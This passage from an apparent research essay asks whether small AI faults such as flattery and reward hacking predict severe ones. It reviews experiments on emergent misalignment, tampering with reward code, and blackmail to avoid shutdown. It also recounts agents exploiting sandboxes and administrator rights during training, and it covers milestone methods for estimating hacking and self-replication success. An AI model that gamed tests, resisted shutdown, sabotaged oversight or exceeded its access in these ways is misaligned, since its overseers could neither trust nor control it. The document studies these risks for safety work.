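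In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. When the researchers trained it only to make the forecast accurate, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent. Part of the improvement came from making the model more likely to leak the password. The researchers avoided this with a rule that blocked any adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk.

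A second danger is that the model might learn to do well only on the first word of its reply, which is what the researchers measured. They checked 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a larger model. The original version leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first word, and the retrained version leaked it in none. This is good evidence against the danger on this narrow task, but a developer who trains on a forecast would need a similar check each time.

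### Forecasts checked against real users

The strongest test of a forecast is to compare it with what happens after release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had a new model write its own. They counted misbehaviour in these replies and compared the rates with those observed after the new model's release. The study covered four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the observed rates.

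They also tried predicting from a library of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The two methods could be compared on 13 occasions when a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The random sample of ordinary conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall on 12 of them, and the library on 7. In three of the library's six misses, all concerning extremism, its prompts had produced no failures in either model, so there was no prediction. Even so, a developer who keeps only the worst past cases seems to lose information about how often the next model will fail.

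The sample's predictions were less impressive when compared with a very simple baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the sample's predictions were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average over all 20. The worst error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something, where the predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering could reduce.

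Another advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from ordinary use, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, elicitation probabilities from conventional tests will be too low, and so will any forecast based on them.

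The simulation is harder to run for agents, because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the responses of these tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. When the imitating model had enough background information, another model could not tell simulated sessions from real ones better than chance. But the method can only find failures common enough to appear in the sample. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The researchers suggest deliberately including more of the riskiest situations and correcting for this afterwards. This could help if old conversations contain the situations that matter, but a new tool may create situations that none of them contain.

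## Whether minor and severe misbehaviour share a cause in trained models

Forecasts of how often a model gives one kind of bad answer do not predict whether the model would do something worse. Many models cheat on programming tasks, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high training or test score in a way the designers did not intend. Cheating could be a useful warning of sabotage even if the two were linked only because more capable models do more of both, but then training a model not to cheat would not reduce sabotage. The common-cause hypothesis is stronger, claiming that one trait produces both. Researchers have tested it by teaching models to misbehave in small ways and checking whether they also start to do worse things.

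### From flattery to tampering

Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early experiment of this kind in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. The tasks gave the model opportunities for increasingly serious misbehaviour. At first it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and later by altering a checklist to hide work it had not done. The final task, used only for testing, gave the model access to the code that calculated its own reward.

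The model rewrote that code in its own favour in 45 of 32,768 tries, and in 7 of those it also edited the tests that would have exposed the change. A copy without this training never did so in 100,000 tries, so by the rule of three its true rate was probably below 0.003 per cent. The trained model's rate was 0.14 per cent, which means the training probably made tampering at least 45 times more common.

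Because the researchers controlled the training, they could establish that this link is causal. But tampering remained rare, and the later training tasks already resembled it, so the model moved from flattery to tampering in several small steps. Retraining the model not to misbehave on the early tasks made it tamper less often but did not stop it, so a developer who fixed only the minor fault would have removed only part of the risk.

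The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) interprets results like this as evidence that models learn more than individual loopholes. In its view, training shapes a model's overall behaviour around whatever an imperfect evaluator rewards most reliably, and the model carries that habit to new tasks.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues skipped the intermediate steps. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on a small set of 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws that the answers did not disclose. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples, including telling users to electrocute themselves and calling for the eradication of humanity. About 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's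 answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, meaning that they went against what the developers intended. The original model gave no such answers. Researchers now call this effect emergent misalignment.

Other teams have since produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, examples of reward hacking and even odd aesthetic preferences. But it doesn't appear in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares two training runs, differing only in their random seed, for each of 11 models. The effect appeared in both runs for 2 models, in one run for 3 and in neither for 6. The 2 models that showed it in both runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were very large, so the effect may be more reliable in the most capable systems.

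Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 sets of bad examples, then tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. For 12 of the sets, they also trained a copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers, and those copies hardly changed. The misbehaviour therefore came from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning in general.

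Some behaviours were already common before the training, so Domingues and colleagues measured how much of the remaining room for misbehaviour each model used up. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour, then

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A model that deceived in 60 per cent of its answers before training and 80 per cent afterwards would score 0.2 divided by 0.4, or 0.5. Here are the averages over the 13 sets for six of the models:

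| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Help with weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Narrow training made most of the models worse in many ways, but it had the least effect on their compliance with requests about weapons, which could do the most harm. This may be because developers train models especially hard to refuse such requests. If so, a rise in everyday deception would be weak evidence that a model had become more likely to help with weapons.

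The results in the top and bottom rows may be misleading. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been plain mistakes. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left much of the model unchanged, which may explain its apparent immunity. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, which matters because the result often changes with the random seed.

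Of the 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions from the original experiment, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The short test was good for estimating how much a model had changed overall but poor for predicting what it would do. Similarly, in the mining data, near misses predicted deaths that mostly came from other hazards.

None of this yet shows that a single trait is responsible. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) provides the most direct evidence, because the researchers changed the suspected common cause itself. They found patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to toxic or hostile characters, and artificially strengthening those patterns made the model misbehave on a wide range of tasks. Some other researchers think that the model infers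 a bad intention from the training data, and others think that the effect comes from the training process. Each group has used its own models and data, so nobody has tested the explanations against one another.

### Cheating learned during training

Reward hacking can arise in ordinary training whenever a model finds a gap in the tests, whereas no developer would deliberately fine-tune a product on bad advice. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks they knew it could exploit, taken from Anthropic's own training.

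In one experiment, a model learned to cheat on its training tasks and began to misbehave in other ways at about the same point in training. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers had it work on the code of a safety project, it tried 12 per cent of the time to weaken the project's ability to detect cheating. Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour, so the cheating was a cause of that misbehaviour and did not just coincide with it. The researchers can't tell from this experiment how often this happens in normal training, because they picked tasks with known loopholes and told the model about the loopholes.

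Wang and colleagues had already found something similar in GPT-4o and o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. After being trained to hack rewards, both models were more deceptive about tool use and sabotaged oversight more, but only GPT-4o invented more facts.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. They also hinted that it could cheat by exiting the program before any test ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. They repeated the training five times, and did the same with a version of the tasks without loopholes.

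They then put each model in simulated situations where it could do serious harm. In one, it could blackmail somebody to stop a new monitoring system. In another, it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to expand its use of AI. The models that had learned to cheat misbehaved more, as measured by a combined score for these and other tests, while the others showed no such increase. This is good causal evidence that a fairly minor fault can lead to serious misbehaviour, though only in simulations and after training that made cheating almost universal.

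Cheating may itself have a precursor. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming tasks with incomplete tests, and also scored them on a complete set of tests that the models never saw. The share of incomplete tests that their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, passed rose to 86%. Its share of the complete tests peaked at 49%, then fell to 12% as the model turned from solving problems to cheating.

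At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model finished solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how someone might exploit any difference between the two. The model got better at answering all three questions before it began to cheat often. At step 40, it submitted an object that compares as equal to anything, and treated this as a correct solution. At step 140, it submitted the same trick while noting that it did not solve the problem.

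The score from these questions predicted later cheating even when the current rate was still low, so it is a leading indicator. It also stayed high when Beigi and colleagues switched to rewarding only honest solutions. The model then cheated less, and a developer who looked only at the rate of cheating would have thought the problem had gone, but the model quickly started cheating again when they restored the faulty tests.

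The evidence that the score also predicts worse behaviour is weaker. Across saved copies of the model from different stages of training, a higher score went with more misbehaviour outside programming, but almost any two things that rise during training will correlate. Beigi and colleagues showed that removing the matching patterns of activity from the model reduced its cheating. Testing whether this also reduces misbehaviour outside programming would be more informative than the correlation.

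### How framing can break the link

Betley and colleagues ran a control that complicates the idea of a shared trait. They fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted the code for teaching a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The code was identical, so the difference must have come from what the requests implied about the reason for writing it.

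A safeguard called inoculation prompting relies on a similar effect. Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues introduced it in 2025 for fine-tuning. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model kept cheating but mostly did not develop the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny got the same result by telling Llama that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour here. The models trained this way scored about as well on tests of serious misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also report that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested, so the safeguard may not be dependable.

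Two models that cheat equally often can carry very different risks, because one may have learned that it can break rules in general and the other that cheating is allowed in a particular exercise. A developer who wants to use the amount of cheating as a warning of more serious misbehaviour would therefore need to know how training presented the cheating. Outsiders rarely have that information.

Asking a model what it thinks of cheating does not reliably show whether learning to cheat will lead it to more serious misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate Llama in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended that view in debate. Yet after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for serious misbehaviour across four training runs, compared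 with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents.

Documents of this kind have other uses. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical training in good behaviour, but first trained them on different accounts of the principles they should follow. The models learned different values. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association in a model but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being bad. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in closely related situations, but that the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. What a model learns from a minor fault therefore depends on its earlier training, and later training can change it again.

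### Exploits that training rewarded

The experiments used loopholes that researchers had planted or selected. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its training had accidentally contained loopholes. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company automatically searched millions of records of past training and testing, including the models' written reasoning.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and studying the outputs. It found a flaw that let it write files where the hidden copy was stored, used this to reach the original program, and submitted that program as its own work. It received a positive reward. Another agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of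 the machine, and changed the time. It also received a reward.

OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the models in the breach. In one run behind the model that did most of the hacking, attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding computer systems also increased. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. Anyone who counted all the messages equally would have missed this change, much as BP's managers missed the danger at Texas City by following the injury rate.

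This retrospective review is the closest thing to field evidence that small exploits in training lead to severe failures, but it is not an experiment, because OpenAI did not train a second model without the faulty rewards for comparison. The model was also becoming more capable during the same period, which could have made it better at finding exploits. Reinforcement learning is supposed to strengthen whatever behaviour earns a reward, so the faulty rewards probably had some effect, but nobody knows how large it was.

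The rewarded behaviour was also very similar to the breach. In both, an agent met an obstacle, looked for a weakness in the systems around it and used that weakness to get past the obstacle. This similarity supports the narrower version of the common-cause hypothesis, that near misses share causes with disasters of the same type, but it is not evidence that flattery or sloppy work leads to hacking.

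The model's setting, as well as its training, affected how often it misbehaved. OpenAI later tested how often a model would compromise outside infrastructure during the same kind of exercise. In preliminary tests, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model had the commercial product's instructions and software instead of the simpler research set-up. A tendency created by training can therefore be common in one setting but rarely appear in another.

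### Fixing a symptom and fixing a cause

If one trait produces many kinds of misbehaviour, training against one kind should reduce the others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) on Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but misbehaviour in their tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data.

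But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

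The researchers got better results by training Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The assistant could only talk, so it had no chance to blackmail anybody. With about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations, the model did as well on the blackmail tests as it had with 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and it did better in the audits. The results depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a step that rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

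Both results are compatible with a common cause. The first kind of training apparently taught the model how to act in one situation, while the second changed something that affected many. Training on test-like scenarios therefore removed a warning sign without fixing its cause. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training encourages that.

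Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, found that good behaviour can spread too. At OpenAI, they replaced 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning with conversations about health, and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. On 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, the model beat one given the same amount of ordinary training. On programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

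Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a version on the same conversations on many subjects but rewarded ordinary helpfulness instead of good traits. The improvement disappeared, so the reward for good traits must have produced it. The size of the effect on cheating is less certain. When they measured misaligned attempts at impossible programming tasks in a different way, the many-subject model rewarded for good traits had a rate of 47.3 per cent, hardly better than the comparison model's 49.7 per cent.

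Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic about current practice. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is based on experience rather than a particular experiment, but the team investigates such failures and works for a company with a strong interest in the training succeeding.

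Attempts to fix misalignment can also hide it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that common remedies for emergent misalignment can leave a model that behaves well in standard tests but badly when some feature of the context triggers the misalignment. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model ordinary safety training in the form of conversations, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

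### Comparing many models

All these experiments changed one model at a time. A regulator or customer, however, has to judge finished models from several developers. They need to know whether the models that misbehave most in small ways are also the most likely to misbehave severely.

No published study appears to have ranked a large number of models by minor misbehaviour and then checked the ranking against severe misbehaviour. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) comes closest. It tested 24 models in 904 simulated scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from flattery to long-term sabotage, and used another model to score the results. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others, with an average correlation of 0.54. A single factor accounted for 60 per cent of the variation.

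This is weaker support for a general trait than it looks, because more capable models also did better, and capability could account for about half of the variation in the common factor. The scenarios were also similar in form and had the same judge, which tends to make results agree. Self-preservation, which includes resisting shutdown and is one of the behaviours that most worry safety researchers, did not follow the pattern. Its link to the common factor was slightly negative but close to zero, so a model's good behaviour in other scenarios gave no reassurance about it.

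Jagadeesh and colleagues found a much weaker pattern in 13 OpenAI models. Their 33 tests came from many sources and differed in format and scoring. The average correlation between two tests was only 0.107, though that was more than chance would produce. When they used the common factor in the other tests to predict a model's rank on a test they had left out, the average correlation was 0.288. It fell to 0.165 after they adjusted for capability. Even two tests of reward hacking did not agree closely.

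The gap between the two studies probably has several causes. Petrova and Burden compared models from nine companies, which vary more than models from one company, and their uniform scenarios would have raised the correlations. The lower figures are probably the better guide for predicting an unfamiliar kind of failure from a familiar one, because a real failure will also look different from the test.

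A study that answered the question would need the following:

1. **Separate measures.** The researchers would decide in advance which behaviours count as minor, such as flattery, cheating on tests and false claims to have finished a task. They would measure severe ones, such as disabling a monitor or breaking out of a sandbox, with different scenarios and different judges.
2. **Many models.** If the true correlation is 0.3, a study needs about 85 independent models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Versions of the same model are not independent, so the real number would be higher.
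3. **Many tries.** Severe behaviour may be rare, and the rule of three shows how many tries each model would need.
4. **An adjustment for capability.** Otherwise the study might show only that stronger models behave differently from weaker ones.
5. **A likelihood ratio.** Suppose that 20 of 100 models do something severe, and that frequent cheating appears in 15 of those and in 20 of the other 80. The ratio is 0.75 divided by 0.25, or 3, so cheating would be a real but modest warning.
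6. **An experiment.** The researchers would train half of the models, chosen at random, not to commit the minor faults, and then see whether severe misbehaviour also fell in situations that the training did not cover.

Petrova and Burden have published their scenarios and scores, so other researchers could start by checking whether flattery predicts sabotage among models of similar capability, though 24 models would give only a rough answer. The sixth step would require the most resources, but without it a developer would know which models to worry about but not whether correcting their small faults makes them safer.

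## Whether partial progress on an attack predicts a complete one

A model that is willing to attack a computer network may lack the ability to finish the attack. Testers measure this ability with long hacking exercises on simulated networks. No model finished one of AISI's exercises until April 2026, so every earlier model scored zero. A zero is a poor measure of ability, because ten failures in ten tries are consistent with a true success rate of up to 26 per cent, and a model that got stuck at the second step scores the same as one that got stuck just before the end.

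Evaluators split an attack exercise into steps and count how many each model completes. The count can rise through several generations of models before any of them completes the whole exercise. It would therefore be a leading indicator if full completion tends to follow.

### From steps to a probability

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to turn steps into an estimated chance of completing the whole task. Evaluators divide the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. They start the agent at the beginning of each milestone, in a prepared state where the earlier work is already done, and record how often it passes. Then they multiply the results:

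$$P(\text{whole task}) = P(M_1) \times P(M_2 \mid M_1) \times \dots \times P(M_k \mid M_{k-1})$$

If an agent's chances of passing five milestones are 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.25, the estimated chance of a complete attack is their product, 0.005, or one success in 200 runs.

The method makes much better use of a limited number of runs. A hundred full runs of this task would have a 61 per cent chance of producing no successes, and only about two would reach the last milestone. With 100 tries at each milestone, the typical error is about a third of the true value, compared with 1.4 times the true value for 100 full runs.

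Phuong and colleagues used the method on tasks that an AI system might need to complete to spread copies of itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes one such task with four milestones. Two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten tries at every milestone, and the reported chance of a full run succeeding was below 1 in 2,700. Forty failures at the whole task would have supported an upper limit of only about 1 in 11, so most of the reassurance came from multiplying the milestone estimates.

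### When the product is wrong

Multiplying the chances of passing each milestone gives the exact chance of completing the attack if each chance is conditional on everything that happened earlier in the same run. Starting the agent from a prepared state measures a slightly different chance, because it leaves out the agent's own history.

Suppose the agent in the five-step example can pass the fifth step only if it understands the network's layout, and that it always understands the layout by the time it has passed the fourth step. When evaluators start the agent afresh at the fifth step, it works out the layout a quarter of the time, so they record a 0.25 chance of passing. In a full run that reaches the fifth step, the true chance is 1. The agent will therefore complete the whole task in 2 per cent of runs, four times the estimate.

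Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme case of dependence between steps. Suppose success at every step depends on one hidden condition, which holds with probability $r$. Two steps tested separately will each succeed with probability $r$, and multiplying these gives $r^2$, but the true chance of completing both is $r$. With five steps and an $r$ of 0.1, the product would be 10,000 times too low. An attacker's steps can succeed together, just as safeguards can fail together. Dependence can also make the product too high, for instance if the agent has spent most of its budget by the time it reaches the later steps.

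Attackers can also try again, and then the risk depends on what a failure costs them. Let $p$ be a small chance of passing each of $k$ milestones, and $B$ the number of tries at individual milestones. The chance of finishing is roughly

$$Bp^k \text{ if each failure sends the agent back to the start}, \qquad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!} \text{ if it keeps its progress.}$$

For the Gemini record, with 97.5 per cent confidence, the chance of finishing stays below 1 per cent for up to 185 tries if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 tries if the agent keeps its progress. Real attackers may well keep some of their progress. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which one AI model used the progress that a different model had already made.

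### Estimates checked against real success rates

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten small tasks, such as repairing a script and using its output in a calculation. For each task, they ran GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o 100 times from start to finish to find the real success rate, and 100 times at each milestone to estimate it.

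The method worked well when a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order. Nine of the ten real rates fell within the method's margin of error. When only the final answer counted, all ten estimates were too low, and seven of the real rates fell outside the margin of error. In eight cases, the real rate was less than twice the estimate. The other two were a scavenger hunt through a set of folders, where the estimate was 39 per cent and the real rate 79 per cent, and the hardest task, where the estimate was 0.1 per cent and the real rate 3 per cent.

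Højmark and colleagues explain that agents found routes to the answer that the milestones did not cover. On the hardest task, these routes account for a factor of about three, because the agent succeeded in 1 per cent of runs even under the strict rule. The remaining factor of ten could be partly luck, because that 1 per cent was a single successful run.

None of the tasks involved hacking, and most were fairly easy for the models. But an attacker also cares only about the result. Every error understated the models' abilities, and the largest was on the rarest success, where evaluators most need the method.

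Phuong and colleagues used a second method for milestones that a model never passed. A human expert picked the first useful move from a ranked list of the model's suggestions, and the further down the list that move was, the more the method reduced its estimate of the model's chance of success. Every move at least halved the estimate, even when the model's first suggestion was good. On a trivial eight-step task of repeatedly doubling a number, the agent succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but the method's estimate was 0.4 per cent, almost exactly what eight halvings give.

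### A 32-step exercise

The best recent evidence comes from The Last Ones, an AISI exercise that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by AISI, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had completed half the steps on average.

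In July, UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the leading American models.

These results allow a rough check on whether steps predict completions. Suppose that every step is equally hard, with a chance $q$ of success, and that a run ends at the first failure. The average number of steps completed is then $q(1-q^{32})/(1-q)$, and the chance of finishing is $q^{32}$. The last column works out the second from the first:

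| Model | Average steps completed | Runs finished | Expected share finished, if steps were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Leading US models (July) | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 80% |

Models that completed more steps also finished more often, so the step count helped predict completion. But the simple formula overestimated the completion rate of every model. It predicted about 25 finished runs out of 50, and there were 17. This is probably because the later steps were harder or because some runs reached their spending limit before the end. The rate for each model is also very uncertain, because each had only ten runs. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate between 7 and 65 per cent.

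The average also doesn't show how much runs vary. Kimi K3 typically got about halfway but finished once, and an attacker who can repeat the attack may need only one success.

Partial scores are harder to interpret when the last stage is much more difficult than the rest. UK AISI and CAISI also used ExploitBench, which gives credit for intermediate stages in exploiting a software flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent without reaching the final stage on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20. In *RangeFactory* (2026), another set of simulated networks, the best model failed on nearly half of the networks even when the researchers told it which services to target and what their known weaknesses were.

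### How much the tester spends

A model may also stop partway because it reaches the evaluator's token limit. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. At a lower limit, a model able to complete the attack would have appeared to fall just short. On shorter hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that one recent model could reliably complete from about 40 minutes of human work to about 4 hours.

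A count of completed attack steps means little unless the budget is reported with it. If the count is still rising when the budget runs out, it is a lower limit on what the model can do.

### From partial to full completion

Full completion came quickly once models were completing part of an exercise. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's second exercise. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts the following month, and doubled its success rate on The Last Ones to 6 in 10. These gains came before the next product release, so tracking progress by releases alone would have missed them.

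AISI then built harder exercises. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while the two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An exercise without a planned route is harder to divide into steps in advance, so evaluators may lose partial progress as an early warning as the tests become more realistic.

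Small improvements in individual skills could produce a jump like this. The security-testing company Irregular found that the same two generations of models differed little on many short challenges. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 100 per cent of the network attack challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on 94 per cent. In a 30-step attack, an agent that passes each step 94 per cent of the time will finish 16 per cent of its runs, while one that passes each step 99.9 per cent of the time will finish 97 per cent. Irregular's challenges are not the steps of Zero Energy, so this calculation shows only how such a jump could happen.

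On challenges that required avoiding detection, the two models scored 52 and 51 per cent. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that Zero Energy did not test this, because no security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A well-defended company would add at least one hard step, and perfect scores on an undefended network cannot be used to estimate a model's chance of completing it.

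### Whether anyone forecast it

Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

AISI's trend estimates had also understated the pace of progress. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI describes the trend as a summary of past results, not a prediction. The trend is also based on short, separate tasks, not on steps completed in the long exercises.

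*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six other ways to forecast agents' abilities, using measures such as a model's computing power, release date or general test performance. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of full completions based on step counts. Someone could have made a crude one before April 2026, since the equal-steps formula gives Opus 4.6 about a one in five chance of finishing The Last Ones on each run. They would then have expected a slightly better model to finish it.

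The clearest advance warning came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced, after testing its unreleased model Astra, that it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets without detailed instructions. OpenAI tested Astra after it was finished, so the warning's lead time was the interval between testing and release.

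### Unable to finish, or stopped

Outside a test, an attack can fall short because the agent isn't able to finish it, which is a near miss of capability, or because a safeguard stops it, which is a near miss of control. (The US term "control near-miss" is different, since it means almost losing control of an agent.) The expected number of severe failures depends on both:

$$\text{attempts} \times P(\text{agent can finish}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail} \mid \text{agent can finish})$$

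Suppose that agents make 1,000 attempts a year, that 1 in 1,000 is competent enough to succeed unless the safeguards stop it, and that the safeguards miss a tenth of the competent attempts. The company should expect one severe failure every ten years. If a new model raises the share of competent attempts to 90 per cent and nothing else changes, the company should expect 90 severe failures a year.

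The old incident log would have shown little sign of this, because only about one attempt a year was good enough to test the safeguards. A long record of failed attacks by weak agents is therefore poor evidence that the safeguards work. Conversely, when a filter blocks an agent at the third step, nobody learns whether it could have completed the remaining 29.

A near miss of capability suggests that a later model, or the same model with a larger budget, will complete the attack, so the record should include the model and budget. Readers should expect that record to go out of date within months. A near miss of control suggests that another attempt will succeed if the safeguard fails, so the record should identify the safeguard and its reliability. For example, AISI's runaway agent could have succeeded that day if the maintainer had been less careful.

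The exercises measure only capability. Evaluators told the models to attack, and they turned off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. A perfect score on Zero Energy is no evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would attack a network without instructions, or that the public version would agree to try. A near miss in controlling a model also requires a different response from a near miss in capability. After its August incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run. The limits and monitoring make it more likely that somebody will stop an attack, but they don't reduce the next model's ability to complete one.

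## Whether monitor flags come early enough and rarely enough to warn

A monitor can stop an attack only if its alarm comes in time and someone can tell it apart from false alarms. Developers use monitors to judge finished outputs, to detect failures already under way, or to warn before failures start. A monitor that checks the log of a finished session can correctly flag that an agent deleted a customer's database, but too late to prevent the deletion.

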